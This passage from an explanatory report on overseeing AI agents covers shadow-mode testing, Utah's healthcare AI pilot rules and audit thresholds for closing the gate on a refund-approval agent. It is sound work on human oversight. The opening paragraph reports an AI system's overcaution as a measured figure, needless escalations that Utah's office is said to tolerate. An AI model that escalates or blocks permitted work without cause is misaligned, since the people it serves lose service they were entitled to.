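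Such tuning could easily improve every agreement figure while making the system more dangerous. Suppose that, in the rebuilt table, the company eliminated all 8.7 needless escalations but also a tenth of the 19.3 warranted ones. Raw agreement would rise from 85% to 92% and kappa from 0.61 to 0.75, but the miss rate would also rise, from 25% to 33%. Utah's office seems aware of this risk. In its data sheet, as quoted by TechTarget, the office welcomed overcaution in a new system and said of reducing it, "we aren't rushing to see that happen". TechTarget also cites a commentary by the Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello, who warns that vendors may change a tool substantially after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

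An organisation can test a new version of the agent on its stored blind cases within hours and reject it if it does worse than the old version. A version that does well still needs a test on fresh cases. During that test, the old version can keep working while the new one runs beside it in shadow mode. If the agent depends on an outside supplier's model, the contract should let the organisation stay on a fixed version of that model until the test is complete.

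### When to close the gate

The conditions for closing a gate should be set before it opens, when nobody yet depends on the agent. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* now requires applicants to state both the benchmarks for moving to the next phase and how they will move back if the indicators worsen. In the pilots that start new treatments, a critical failure or severe adverse event is reported to the state within 24 hours, and a doctor then goes back to reviewing every case.

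For returned goods, the company might adopt four rules:

- Close at once if the agent approves a refund above a stated amount that a person would plainly have refused.
- Close if a monthly audit of about 910 approvals finds six or more that should have been blocks.
- Increase the audit if the agent's block rate leaves its usual range for two weeks.
- Close whenever the agent changes, until the new version has passed.

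The second rule will sometimes close the gate on a sound agent. If the true miss rate is 5%, the chance of this is 4% in any month, or about 40% over a year. A company that finds this too disruptive can first hold all refunds for a few days while staff review several hundred more approvals, then close the gate fully only if the review confirms the problem.

Closing a gate should require less proof than opening it, because opening by mistake exposes customers or the company to harm that may go unseen for months, while closing by mistake takes up some clerks' time. A reasonable suspicion that the miss rate has passed its limit is enough to close the gate. Before it reopens, the agent should have to pass a test on new cases, and the earlier failure should stay on its record.

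All this depends on having people who can take the work back. If the gate closes in a month with 10,000 requests, staff must take over about 9,000 cases that the agent had been approving alone. A company that has moved its reviewers to other jobs will be reluctant to close the gate, whatever its rules require. The audit also keeps a few people in practice, but its 910 reviews a month are only about a tenth of the work. The company needs a plan for the rest, such as slower service or a temporary return to the £200 rule.
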